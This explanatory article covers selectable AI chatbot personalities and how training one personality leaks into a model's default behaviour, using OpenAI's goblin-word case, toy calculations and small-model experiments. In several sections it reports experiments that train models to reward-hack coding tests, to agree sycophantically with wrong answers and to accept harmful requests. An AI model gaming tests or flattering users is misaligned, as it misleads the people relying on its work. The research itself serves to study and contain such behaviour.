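# Selectable AI personalities: how to keep each one's training from changing the whole model

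## How selectable personalities are built and how their training spreads

A selectable personality is a way of responding that a chat assistant's user can pick from a menu. OpenAI defines it as the style and tone ChatGPT uses in its replies, and says the choice changes neither what the assistant can do nor the safety rules it follows. The menu, labelled "Base style and tone", has a Default setting and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, found the same seven options on 20 October 2026, along with four characteristics that users can turn up or down (warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists). OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list no change to the menu in the rest of that month.

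The personality a user selects in ChatGPT applies to every chat, including old ones. But an email draft or a piece of code follows the user's instructions for that text rather than the personality, and a saved preference for serious answers can tone down a playful personality.

ChatGPT's earlier presets included "Cynic", "Robot", "Listener" and "Nerd", according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). OpenAI introduced five of the present names with the GPT-5.1 models in November 2025. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo explained that the company offers a range because a single default cannot meet everyone's needs.

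Amazon also offers four styles for its Alexa+ assistant: Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy. Each combines settings for five dimensions: expressiveness, emotional openness, formality, directness and humour. Sassy includes some censored profanity, so Amazon blocks it when the children's mode is on. By contrast, Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* announces that the company is removing the Concise, Explanatory and Formal presets from its assistant Claude and converting users' own styles into "skills", add-ons that a user enables and calls up with a typed command. It adds that users can describe the same tone and format in their standing instructions.

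Selecting a personality should not change the model's default character or its core character. The default character is how the model behaves when the user has selected no personality. The core character is the set of values, honesty and limits that should hold under every personality. Both are at risk when a developer trains a personality as well as describing it in words, because the training can alter replies to people who never chose it. For example, OpenAI rewarded a fondness for goblins only in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, but it also appeared elsewhere in ChatGPT.

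### Prompting and training

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Weights are shared if the same set is used for every personality a user can select. The system prompt is text, usually hidden from the user, that a developer places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to reproduce a set of example replies. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own replies, called rollouts. A grader gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Developers often add a KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, typically a frozen copy of the model from before training. The training context is the system prompt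 or other cue present during training.

The easiest personality to build is a system prompt alone. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, and deleting the prompt removes it. However, the model can be pressed into dropping the personality. Nathan Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* ranks the ways of changing a model's manner by effect and effort, with prompting lowest, then steering (adding a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs), then training. Lambert judges that prompting works surprisingly well but is not stable. In *Open Character Training*, a 2025 paper, Lambert, Maiya, Bartsch and Hubinger trained a classifier to recognise which persona had produced a reply, then told the models to break out of character. Prompted personas broke easily and steered ones held inconsistently, while fine-tuned ones kept showing their traits.

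That durability is a good reason to train a personality, but it also causes the problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the Nerdy personality combined a system prompt asking for a playful, nerdy mentor with a reward designed to encourage that style. Users can't tell a prompted personality from a trained one, because the menu shows a name and a short description for both.

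### A toy model of the spread

A small calculation shows why a reward given under one personality can change the others. The log-odds of a verbal tic, such as a pet word, are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that a reply contains the tic to the chance that it does not. Suppose these log-odds are the sum of two terms.

log-odds with the personality on = *b* + *c*

log-odds with the personality off = *b*

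The term *b* applies to all replies, and *c* applies only when the personality is on. If the tic starts at 0.1% of replies whether the personality is on or off, *b* is about −6.91 and *c* is zero.

If training rewards the tic only when the personality is on, the tic's log-odds are *b* + *c* in every rewarded reply, so a small increase in *b* helps exactly as much as the same increase in *c*. Ordinary training moves each parameter in proportion to how much it helps, so it moves the two equally. If each rises by 1, the log-odds with the personality on go up by 2, and the tic reaches about 0.73% of replies. With the personality off, they go up by 1 and the tic reaches about 0.27%, which is 2.7 times its earlier rate, even though training never rewarded it there. The log-odds also go up by 1 for any other personality that uses the same *b*.

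Freezing *b* stops this, because half of the change had reached everyone else through *b*. Training can then move only *c*, so the rate with the personality off stays at 0.1% however long the training lasts. The personality can still learn the tic fully, since *c* can rise by 2 on its own and bring the rate to the same 0.73%.

This is an illustration, and real networks do not split so cleanly. No one can isolate the weights that make up *b* and lock them, because the same weights serve many behaviours in many contexts. Experiments do show something loosely like the two terms. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned small open-weight models to show a habit under one system prompt, then ran them with the activations at a single layer replaced by those of the model before fine-tuning. They did this either at the opening of the input, which contains the system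 prompt, or at the short header that introduces the assistant's turn and is identical in every context. When a habit of mentioning goblins had stayed close to its training prompt, the swap at the opening removed much of it. When the habit had spread widely, the swap at the header had more effect. Most models fell somewhere between, so it is safer to think of *b* and *c* as proportions of a mixture than as separate parts.

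### Measuring leakage

Leakage occurs when a behaviour trained in one context appears in other contexts where the developer did not want it. Some spread is welcome and does not count as leakage. If a model becomes better at arithmetic while training under a Professional prompt, nobody would want the gain confined to users who chose Professional.

Zhao and colleagues measure how well a behaviour stays put by its narrowness, the rate of the behaviour in its training context minus its average rate in other contexts:

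narrowness(*t*) = *B*(*t*; *t*) − (1/*n*) × [*B*(*s*₁; *t*) + … + *B*(*s*ₙ; *t*)]

Here *t* is the training context, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the other contexts in the test, and *B*(*s*; *t*) is the share of replies showing the behaviour when a model trained in *t* answers in *s*. The average excludes prompts that explicitly ask for the behaviour. In the toy model, narrowness after training is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 percentage points with *b* free, and 0.63 points with *b* frozen and *c* raised by 2.

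Measured narrowness varies widely. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It did so in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and in 39.4% on average under others, a narrowness of 16.6 points. They also trained it under the same prompt to cheat on coding tasks by writing solutions that pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones, a form of reward hacking. It cheated at nearly the same rate under that prompt (69.0%) as under others (69.5% on average), a narrowness of −0.5 points. Under a "playful mentor" prompt, which is closer to a personality that a product would offer, narrowness was 61.9 points for goblins, 26.0 for sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's wrong answer) and 18.5 for reward hacking.

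The last three figures don't establish that bad habits spread beyond a personality more easily than harmless ones, because part of the gap may only reflect how firmly each behaviour took hold. A behaviour that appears in 30% of replies in its own context cannot have a narrowness above 30. The average can also hide one context where a habit spreads heavily, and a score near zero can mean either that the habit appears everywhere or that the model hardly learned it. It helps to read the rates inside and outside the habit's own context alongside the difference between them.

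### Routes of spread

In the toy model, the effects of training spread through shared parameters. Training under the personality changes weights that also produce the default replies, so the default character changes too. A contrary instruction may not fully undo the change. Zhao and colleagues tested spread in the other direction, from the default into a prompted context. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B without a system prompt to accept harmful requests, then gave it a system prompt telling it to refuse. The fine-tuned model accepted 100% of harmful requests without the prompt and 26.2% with it, while the original model had accepted none in either case.

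Behaviour can also spread through training data. Developers often reuse a model's replies as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, sometimes for the next model in the line. If replies written under a personality are included without their system prompt, the later training teaches the personality's habits as general ones. In the toy model with *b* frozen, the tic appears in 0.73% of replies with the personality on and still in 0.1% with it off. If half of the next round's examples come from each condition and all are labelled as default replies, a model that fits them exactly will use the tic in about 0.4% of default replies. That is four times the original rate, even though the first round of training did not raise it. OpenAI found many goblin and gremlin examples in the fine-tuning data of a later model, GPT-5.5, and describes this kind of reuse as a feedback loop.

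A personality made by prompt alone therefore still carries some risk. Running it changes no weights, but its replies can end up in someone's training set.

Training can spread in a third way, even when the shared term doesn't change and no data is reused. The toy model treats the personality as either on or off, but a network can apply part of what it learned when a new prompt partly matches the training context. If a prompt counts as half a match, half of *c* applies. With *b* frozen and *c* at 2, the tic then appears in about 0.27% of replies under that prompt, the same rate that the leak through *b* produced earlier. A developer who tested only the default setting would see a rate of 0.1% and conclude that the tic had not spread beyond its intended personality.

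*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides some support for this. Its experiments trained models on stories with characters who react in opposite ways to a trigger, and the assistant afterwards behaved like whichever character resembled it more. The result held for other personas set up by system prompt. These experiments tested resemblance between characters, which is close to the case of menu personalities but not the same. Resemblance is also harder to test for than the other routes. Zhao and colleagues define a context as a fixed system prompt in their experiments, but they note that a context can also build up over several turns of conversation, or come from a user's framing or a document. A long, joking exchange might bring out a playful personality's habits even when no personality is selected.

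### Five approaches

Developers can train a personality in several ways, which differ mainly in how they handle the shared term. Reinforcement learning on shared weights rewards each personality under its own system prompt and doesn't restrict where the updates fall. Context-gated training also updates the shared weights but penalises any change in how the model answers under the default prompt, which comes close to holding *b* fixed. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that explicitly asks for the unwanted trait, which reduces the pressure to make it a general habit, and removes the instruction afterwards. Separate adapters freeze the original model and give each personality its own small set of added parameters, usually a kind called LoRA. Routing either sends each request to the adapter or expert that should handle it, or decides during training which parameters each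 example may update.

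## Reinforcement learning on shared weights

The simplest way to train a personality is to run ordinary reinforcement learning under its own system prompt, updating every weight in the model. The developer puts the prompt before each user request in a batch. The model writes several replies to each request, and a grader scores them on how well they fit the personality, and usually on helpfulness and safety too.

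The other personalities are trained through the same steps, each with its own prompts and rewards, and all of this training changes the same weights. If the developer uses a KL penalty, it is normally computed on the same prompts as the reward. The penalty therefore limits change under the prompt of the personality being trained, and protects replies under other prompts only indirectly.

Each reply is scored as a whole, so training also reinforces features that didn't affect the score. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, a reply's advantage is its score minus the average score of the replies to the same request. Suppose seven of eight replies score 0.8, and the eighth, which mentions a goblin, scores 0.9. The average is 0.8125, so the goblin reply has an advantage of +0.0875 and each of the others −0.0125. Training then makes all the words of the eighth reply more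 likely, including "goblin", even if only the joke around it raised the score. Many versions of GRPO also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The goblin reply's advantage is then about +2.65 whether it led by 0.1 or by 0.001, so a slight preference in the grader can affect training as much as a strong one when the replies are otherwise tied.

A charming reply can be unsafe, so combining the scores for personality, helpfulness and safety takes some care. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes a gate that gives the minimum reward to any reply that breaks the safety policy, whatever its other scores. Adding the scores together would not have been enough, because in one audit 87.8% of the replies that broke the policy had scored at least 3 out of 5 on the company's model of human preferences.

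### How an update reaches other prompts

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use a known formula for the effect of training at one prompt on the replies at another. If training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, then

rate of change of log π(*y*|*x*) = average over training prompts *x*′ of Cov[*r*(*x*′, *y*′), *K*]

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability of reply *y* to prompt *x*, *r* is the reward, and *y*′ ranges over the model's replies to *x*′. *K* measures how much a weight change that makes *y*′ more likely at *x*′ also makes *y* more likely at *x*. For a personality, *x* is an ordinary request and *x*′ is a request with the personality's prompt in front. If goblin replies earn above-average rewards at *x*′, and the weights that produce them also produce goblin replies at *x*, the covariance is positive and goblin replies become more common at *x*. If the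 two prompts used separate parameters, *K* would be zero and training at *x*′ would not change the replies at *x*.

Li and colleagues tested this with a tiny transformer (101,706 parameters) on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. Their grader accepted the right answer and one designated wrong answer per problem, and they varied how many problems had the same wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted replies. Training cut this to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, but left it at 16.0%, give or take 5 points, when all 64 problems had the same one. In a version with separate parameters for each problem, the result barely depended on how many problems had the same wrong answer. The effect of sharing a wrong answer is more certain than the direction of the change, since at higher learning rates even the wrong answers accepted on a single problem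 became more common.

The fall to 2.5% is relevant to personalities too. When a grader rejects an answer to one prompt, training makes that answer less likely on other prompts as well, because they share the same weights. Penalising a tic in the default character's training could therefore counteract a personality's training that rewarded it. This effect is absent if the default reward doesn't depend on the tic, which was presumably the case at OpenAI, since it did not know it was rewarding goblins.

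### The goblin case

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. It says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

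A larger increase with GPT-5.4 led to a second investigation, which found that creature words were especially common among users who had selected the Nerdy personality. Its system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and instructed the model to undercut pretension with playful language and to acknowledge and enjoy the strangeness of the world. The wording OpenAI published does not mention goblins or any other creature, yet Nerdy accounted for 66.7% of ChatGPT's goblin mentions and only 2.5% of its responses.

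The investigators then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare replies generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same tasks that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the replies with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

This explained the mentions of goblins under the Nerdy prompt but not elsewhere, because OpenAI had applied the reward only with that prompt. So the investigators tracked the two words during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's other replies.

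OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. They increased again with GPT-5.5, which never launched with Nerdy. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause.

### Strong concentration and real leakage

Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its rate of goblin mentions per response was 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7 times the ChatGPT average. The rate for all other responses was 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34 times the average. On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

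Nerdy's large share of goblin mentions doesn't show that the habit stayed within that personality, because the rates inside and outside Nerdy can rise together without changing its share. Suppose there is one goblin mention per 100,000 responses outside Nerdy and 78 per 100,000 within it. If training multiplies both rates by ten, they become 10 and 780. The ratio is still 78, and Nerdy still accounts for two-thirds of all mentions, but people who never selected it see ten times as many goblin mentions as before.

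Narrowness, the gap between the two rates, is misleading here as well. If each mention comes in a separate response, narrowness rises from 77 to 770 per 100,000, which looks like better containment. To detect the leak, a developer needs to compare the rate outside the personality before and after training.

The near-equal relative rise also suggests that almost all of the change was in the toy model's shared term, because for a rare word, equal relative rises mean nearly equal rises in log-odds. If so, the large gap between Nerdy and the rest came mainly from something else, such as the wording of the prompt or earlier rounds of training. This reading is rough, because the 78-fold ratio comes from users' conversations and the parallel rise from samples taken during training.

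### How much the account establishes

The 175% rise does not by itself show leakage. For every 100 goblin mentions before GPT-5.1, there were 275 afterwards. If two-thirds of the 275 came from Nerdy users, the share OpenAI found later, about 92 came from everyone else. That is below the original 100, so Nerdy users could account for the whole increase. The evidence for leakage is the tracking with and without the prompt and, to a lesser extent, GPT-5.5.

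The audit is good evidence that the reward favoured replies with creatures in them. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21, with the reward favouring creatures in 16 of them. If the 21 datasets were independent and the reward had no bias either way, a share at least that high would occur about 1.3% of the time. The real probability of a coincidence is somewhat higher, because the investigators chose this reward for standing out from the others.

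The audit does not show that the word "goblin" itself raised the score, because replies containing it may also have been funnier or livelier. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the same replies again would separate the two explanations. Training reinforces the word either way, so the explanation makes little difference to how the tic spreads. It does affect the repair, because if the grader rewards whimsy in general, training will probably reinforce another whimsical word once "goblin" is removed.

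The parallel rise is the most direct evidence of transfer, and OpenAI says the evidence "suggests" its conclusion. Something else in the same training run could have raised both rates, such as a general reward that also gave higher scores to playful replies. OpenAI published no absolute rates, so readers can't tell whether an ordinary user saw a goblin mentioned once in a hundred replies or once in a hundred thousand. It also did not report training a second copy of the model in the same way but without the preference for creatures.

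Training four such copies could also separate the effect of shared weights from the effect of reused data. Two would train with the original Nerdy reward and two with a corrected one, and one copy in each pair would then be fine-tuned on its own replies. A rise in the default rate without reuse would be due to the shared weights, and any further rise in the copy with reuse would be due to the data. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* attributes the spread to other modes to the feedback loop in training, but OpenAI has published nothing that divides the effect between the two causes. GPT-5.5 doesn't settle the question either, because it may have inherited the habit through its fine-tuning data, through a Nerdy reward still in use during its training, or through both.

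Transfer through shared weights is nonetheless very plausible. It needs no mechanism beyond the one Li and colleagues describe, and Zhao and colleagues have reproduced goblin leakage in controlled experiments on small models. In those experiments, they also tested persona-preserving regularization (PPR), a penalty meant to prevent the leakage.

### The loop through reused outputs

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that starts when training rewards a playful style and some of the rewarded replies contain a tic. The tic becomes more common in rollouts, the developer fine-tunes on those rollouts, and the model becomes even more likely to produce it. The company adds that preference data, in which people or models choose the better of two replies, can spread a habit in the same way.

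The goblin figures allow a rough estimate of how much one turn of the loop could raise the default rate. Suppose a developer samples replies in the same proportions as ChatGPT's traffic, removes the system prompts, and trains a model that reproduces the mixture exactly. The new default rate would equal the old average over all users, about 2.9 times (1 / 0.34) the old rate outside Nerdy. If Nerdy supplied 10% of the examples instead of 2.5%, the default rate would be 8.7 times as high as the old rate outside Nerdy. Keeping the prompts attached would avoid this, although the examples could still affect other replies through the shared weights. OpenAI does not say whether it kept the prompts in its examples.

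Microsoft AI also reuses outputs. It collects replies from reinforcement learning and fine-tunes an earlier checkpoint on them, a step it calls self-distillation. About a million examples are enough for the checkpoint to match the model that generated them. The company uses the technique to recover from failed training runs and to carry progress over to new generations of its base model. It also used self-distillation to remove the need for a special prompt template. The first round of training used the template to elicit step-by-step reasoning, and Microsoft AI then reformatted the resulting examples so that the model would reason in its ordinary chat format. Developers want reasoning to become part of the model's default behavior, but the same procedure would also make a selectable personality part of the default character.

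Some researchers deliberately make a persona the model's default behaviour. In *R²A*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on descriptions and examples of an "Accountable-Professional" persona, which asks for missing information and admits when a task is not feasible. They then removed the description and continued with reinforcement learning under the default prompt, rewarding the persona's behaviour where the task called for it. The resulting model behaves like the persona without a prompt. In their tests, it did better overall than the original model, with or without the persona in its prompt.

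### Why the remedies act at different points

OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins, filtered creature words out of the training data, and added an instruction to Codex's prompt. Each measure acts on a different part of the process, and none could replace the others.

Removing the reward stops training from reinforcing the tic further, but it does not undo what the model has already learned. Old replies that contain the tic also remain in the fine-tuning data, where a later model can learn it without ever being rewarded for it.

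Filtering the data breaks the loop where rollouts become training examples, but a filter only catches what its designers know to look for. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A longer list of forbidden words removes more of the tic but also more harmless examples. If the faulty reward stays in place, the next round of training will produce the tic again.

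The Codex instruction changes no weights, so it has no effect in products that don't include it. OpenAI also published a command for starting Codex without it. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in GPT-5.5's prompt and told the model not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". It was the only measure available for a model that had already been through the faulty training.

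Retiring Nerdy also did not change the model's weights. If its users had moved to the other settings and seen goblins mentioned at the usual rate there, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. The remaining third, spread across everyone else, would have continued. This explains how mentions could drop sharply in March while the model still tended to bring up goblins.

### Microsoft's single default style

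Microsoft AI explains its training in much more detail than OpenAI's goblin post does, but it describes training for one default manner, with no reward reserved for a particular selectable personality. A style guide specifies a professional tone, few emojis and no flattering introductions, and allows playfulness only when the user directly asks for it. Model-based judges score each reply 0, 1 or 2 for style, and this score applies only once the reply has met the safety constraints and any requirements that a program can check.

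The company's instruction-following training data includes requests to adopt a role, show certain personality traits or express an emotional state, alongside requests about length, format and vocabulary. A judge checks each reply against a list of requirements. This rewards the model for following descriptions in general, so an oddity in how the judge scores one persona should have less influence when there are many others. The arithmetic experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that an oddity affecting every persona would be worse. In that experiment, training on shared weights suppressed mistakes accepted under few prompts and was most likely to amplify those accepted under all of them.

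Microsoft AI trained separate specialist models for science and coding, for agentic work, and for helpfulness and safety, then combined them into one model by fine-tuning on their replies. It filtered the helpfulness and safety specialist's replies for style, structure and known defects. Such a filter could keep a tic out of the combined model if someone had already noticed the tic.

### When other training weakens a personality

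Leakage can also run the other way, with training unrelated to style changing the personalities. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the answer to a maths or coding problem is correct. The reward doesn't depend on style, but training can still change style if some ways of writing lead to more correct answers than others.

Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, describe this as a filter. In a simplified model of training, each style's share of the replies gets multiplied by

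1 + (*e*^(1/β) − 1) × μ

and the shares are then rescaled to add up to one. Here μ is the chance that the original model answers correctly in that style, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose a model uses a plain style and a childlike style equally often, and answers correctly 80% of the time in the first and 40% in the second. With β = 0.5, the multipliers are about 6.1 and 3.6, so the plain style's share rises from 50% to 63%, although nobody rewarded plainness.

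Oh and colleagues' remedy, PerMix-RLVR, trains the model with a variety of personas in the prompt. For each maths problem, the algorithm adds a randomly chosen persona as a system prompt. The model writes a group of answers, a program checks them, and GRPO updates the weights as usual. The reward still depends only on correctness. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on grade-school maths and tested it with personas it had not met in training. They trained a small set of added parameters rather than the full model, but every persona used the same set, so this still counts as training on shared weights.

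The first two columns below are scores from PersonaGym, a role-playing test in which language models act as judges. The consistency score measures whether the model keeps to its assigned identity, and the linguistic habits score measures whether its tone and vocabulary suit the persona. The last two columns show accuracy on MATH500, a set of harder maths problems, first averaged over 16 personas and then for the persona with the lowest accuracy.

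| Training | Consistency | Linguistic habits | Mean accuracy | Worst persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.19 | 2.44 | 42.5% | 28.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.53 | 2.31 | 34.6% | 30.3% |
| Ordinary RLVR | 3.06 | 2.13 | 46.8% | 34.0% |
| PerMix-RLVR | 3.41 | 2.44 | 47.1% | 41.0% |

Ordinary RLVR made the model better at maths and slightly worse at staying in character. PerMix-RLVR kept the gain in maths, raised consistency above its original level and restored the score for linguistic habits. It also helped most with the personas that had reduced accuracy most, raising the lowest accuracy by 7 points over ordinary RLVR.

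Ordinary RLVR lowered consistency by only 0.13 points, and Oh and colleagues give no margin of error for the drop. Supervised fine-tuning on the same maths problems lowered it five times as much, so the problem is not limited to reinforcement learning. The average over all five PersonaGym scores rose slightly under ordinary RLVR, from 2.76 to 2.79, because the model did better on measures such as avoiding toxic replies. Oh and colleagues also compared two released models playing a kindergartener. A judge found Llama-3.1-8B more childlike than the much larger, RLVR-trained Qwen3-32B in 50.2% of pairs and less childlike in 33.0%, but the two models differ in many ways besides their use of RLVR.

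PerMix-RLVR is an easy precaution for a developer with a menu of personalities, since it only adds prompts to training that would take place anyway. It differs from the Nerdy training in that no grader scored the style of the replies, so none could reward mentions of goblins. Oh and colleagues measured how well the model adopts a persona when asked, but not whether training with so many personas changes how it writes when no persona is requested.

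## Training a personality while holding the default character fixed

The method of Oh and colleagues does not protect the replies of users who asked for no persona. Context-gated training builds that protection into the training objective. In the toy model, training can still change both *b* and *c*, but the objective penalizes changes to *b*, which favors learning the personality through changes that take effect only under its prompt.

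Zhao and colleagues arrived at their version, persona-preserving regularization (PPR), by asking why a habit sometimes stays under its training prompt and sometimes spreads.

### Distance from the default

In the Persona Hierarchy Model, a persona is the character that a prompt brings out in the language model. The default persona appears when there is no system prompt, and it also influences replies under every other prompt, where a local persona is added to it. On this account, if the training prompt brings out a persona close to the default, training changes the default persona, which all prompts share, and the habit spreads. If it brings out a distant one, training mostly changes the local persona, and the habit doesn't spread.

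To test this, Zhao and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on four behaviours: goblin mentions, short reasoning on maths problems, sycophancy and reward hacking. They trained each behaviour separately under each of 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", personas such as a journalist, an angel and a homunculus, and a string of random characters. Each fine-tuned model then answered new questions under its training prompt and under others. Each run trained a small set of added parameters (a LoRA of rank 32), which stayed active under every prompt, so the behaviour could spread beyond the training prompt.

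They measured how far each prompt was from the default before any fine-tuning:

distance(*s*) = average over middle layers of [1 − cos(μ(*s*), μ(default))]

Here μ(*s*) is the model's average activation at the last token of the input, over 10,000 passages of web text, each preceded by prompt *s*. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so a prompt that leaves the model in its default state has a distance of zero. A developer could calculate this distance for a proposed personality prompt before any training.

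Learning tended to be narrower when the distance was greater. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, which accounts for roughly half and a third of the variation in narrowness. (The paper's abstract mistakenly describes this as a correlation with similarity.) Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance only to rank prompts, because it doesn't predict how far a given behaviour will spread.

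Another possible explanation for the correlation is that models can tell unusual prompts apart more easily. A prompt that is far from the default is probably far from most other prompts too. Narrowness is an average over many contexts, at most one of which is the default, so the correlation can't distinguish this explanation from a shared default persona. Under either explanation, a distinctive prompt is a better choice than a bland one for confining a habit.

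In the activation-swapping experiment, broad habits depended more on the assistant header and narrow ones more on the system prompt, which is some evidence for a shared part. The middle layers mattered most. In a Qwen3-4B model that had learned reward hacking under "You are a helpful assistant", restoring the original activations at the header in layer 16 alone cut the hacking rate from 72% to 46%, while swaps in the earliest and latest layers left it unchanged. But the header comes after the system prompt, so its activations can already contain information from that prompt. Swapping them may remove some of the local persona along with the default one.

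### Why earlier training widens later spread

Experiments that changed the distance provide stronger evidence. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on one behaviour with no system prompt, then on the same or another behaviour under a different prompt. When only the second stage taught the model to mention goblins, they appeared in 63.8% of replies under the training prompt and 0.4% under other prompts, averaged over three training prompts. When both stages taught it, the rates were 72.8% and 68.0%.

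The first stage alone produced 46.4%, which is much of that 68.0%. But the second stage added about 22 points in contexts where it had produced almost no goblins on its own. Spread also widened when the two stages taught different behaviours. For example, teaching goblins first cut the narrowness of sycophancy from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

The first stage had moved the other prompts' persona vectors towards the default. This would correspond to a larger *K* in Li and colleagues' formula, meaning that the two prompts now rely on more of the same weights, so an update under one has more effect under the other.

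A second experiment deliberately reduced the distance. The model first learned to answer 8,000 web passages under one prompt as it would have under another, then learned a behaviour under the playful mentor prompt. The table shows how far that prompt was from the default after the first stage, and how narrow each behaviour was after the second.

| First stage | Distance | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
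|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor answers like the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor answers like an amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Mentor answers like a competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo answers like an amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching the default reduced narrowness most for all three behaviours. The last row is a control that involves neither the mentor nor the default prompt. It barely changed the distance, yet narrowness fell 9 points for sycophancy and rose 7.5 for reward hacking, so differences of that size between rows mean little. The drops of about 20 points in the second row are large enough to be meaningful.

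These results matter to anyone adding a personality to a finished product, because the model has usually had a lot of training in its default state. They may also help explain the goblin case. The playful mentor prompt repeats OpenAI's description of the Nerdy personality almost word for word, and in a freshly fine-tuned small model it kept goblins well confined to that personality. ChatGPT's long training history could have made the same prompt confine them less well. The scale of measurement could also explain the difference, since a rise from almost nothing to 0.4% of replies looks negligible in a narrowness score but would be conspicuous in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

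A personality that keeps the default character's values and limits has to resemble the default in those respects, but that resemblance makes whatever the developer teaches next spread more widely.

### A penalty on changes to the default

PPR leaves the distance alone and penalises the spread itself. For supervised fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues minimise the sum of two terms:

loss = −average of log *f*(*y* | personality prompt, *x*) + average of KL[*f*₀(· | default prompt, *x*) ‖ *f*(· | default prompt, *x*)]

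Here *f* is the model in training, *f*₀ is a frozen copy from before training, *x* is a user's request and *y* is an example reply. The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss under the personality's prompt. The second is zero when the model answers under the default prompt exactly as it did before training, and grows as those answers change.

The toy model shows why the two terms need not conflict. Suppose 60% of the example replies contain the tic, which starts at 0.1% everywhere. The slopes of the loss are

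slope in *c* = (rate with the personality on) − 60%

slope in *b* = (rate with the personality on) − 60% + (rate with it off) − 0.1%

Without the penalty, the last two terms of the second line disappear and the slopes are identical. Any *b* and *c* that add up to 0.41 then fit the examples perfectly. Ordinary training moves both equally, so *b* rises from −6.91 to −3.25 and *c* from 0 to 3.66, and the tic appears in 3.7% of default replies. With the penalty, both slopes are zero only if the rate is 60% with the personality on and 0.1% with it off, so training has to return *b* to −6.91 and raise *c* to 7.31.

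The penalty doesn't weaken the personality in this example because *c* alone can produce the tic. In a real network, the two terms conflict wherever the same weights can't satisfy both. The toy model also suggests that the penalty protects less well as prompts move away from the default. Under a prompt that counts as half a match for the personality, the tic appears in 19% of replies without the penalty and still in 3.7% with it.

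A variant called replay gets nearly the same effect from data. The penalty can be rewritten as

KL[*f*₀ ‖ *f*] = −(average of log *f*(*y*) over replies *y* that *f*₀ writes) + a constant

The first part is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the original model's own replies. A developer can therefore sample replies from the model under the default prompt before training starts, then fine-tune on a mix of these and the personality's examples. Sampling makes this an approximation, but the frozen copy no longer has to run during training.

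Zhao and colleagues tried both versions on models learning a habit under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", a hard case because that prompt is nearly the default. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed the habit under the training prompt, and the average percentage across the other prompts tested.

| Model and method | Goblins, training prompt | Goblins, others | Hacking, training prompt | Hacking, others |
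|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no penalty | 56.0 | 39.4 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, forward KL | 61.0 | 4.5 | 74.2 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, replay | 62.7 | 4.0 | 85.1 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no penalty | 60.1 | 50.5 | 87.9 | 87.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, forward KL | 64.0 | 6.1 | 86.7 | 24.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, replay | 64.7 | 5.4 | 86.7 | 25.0 |

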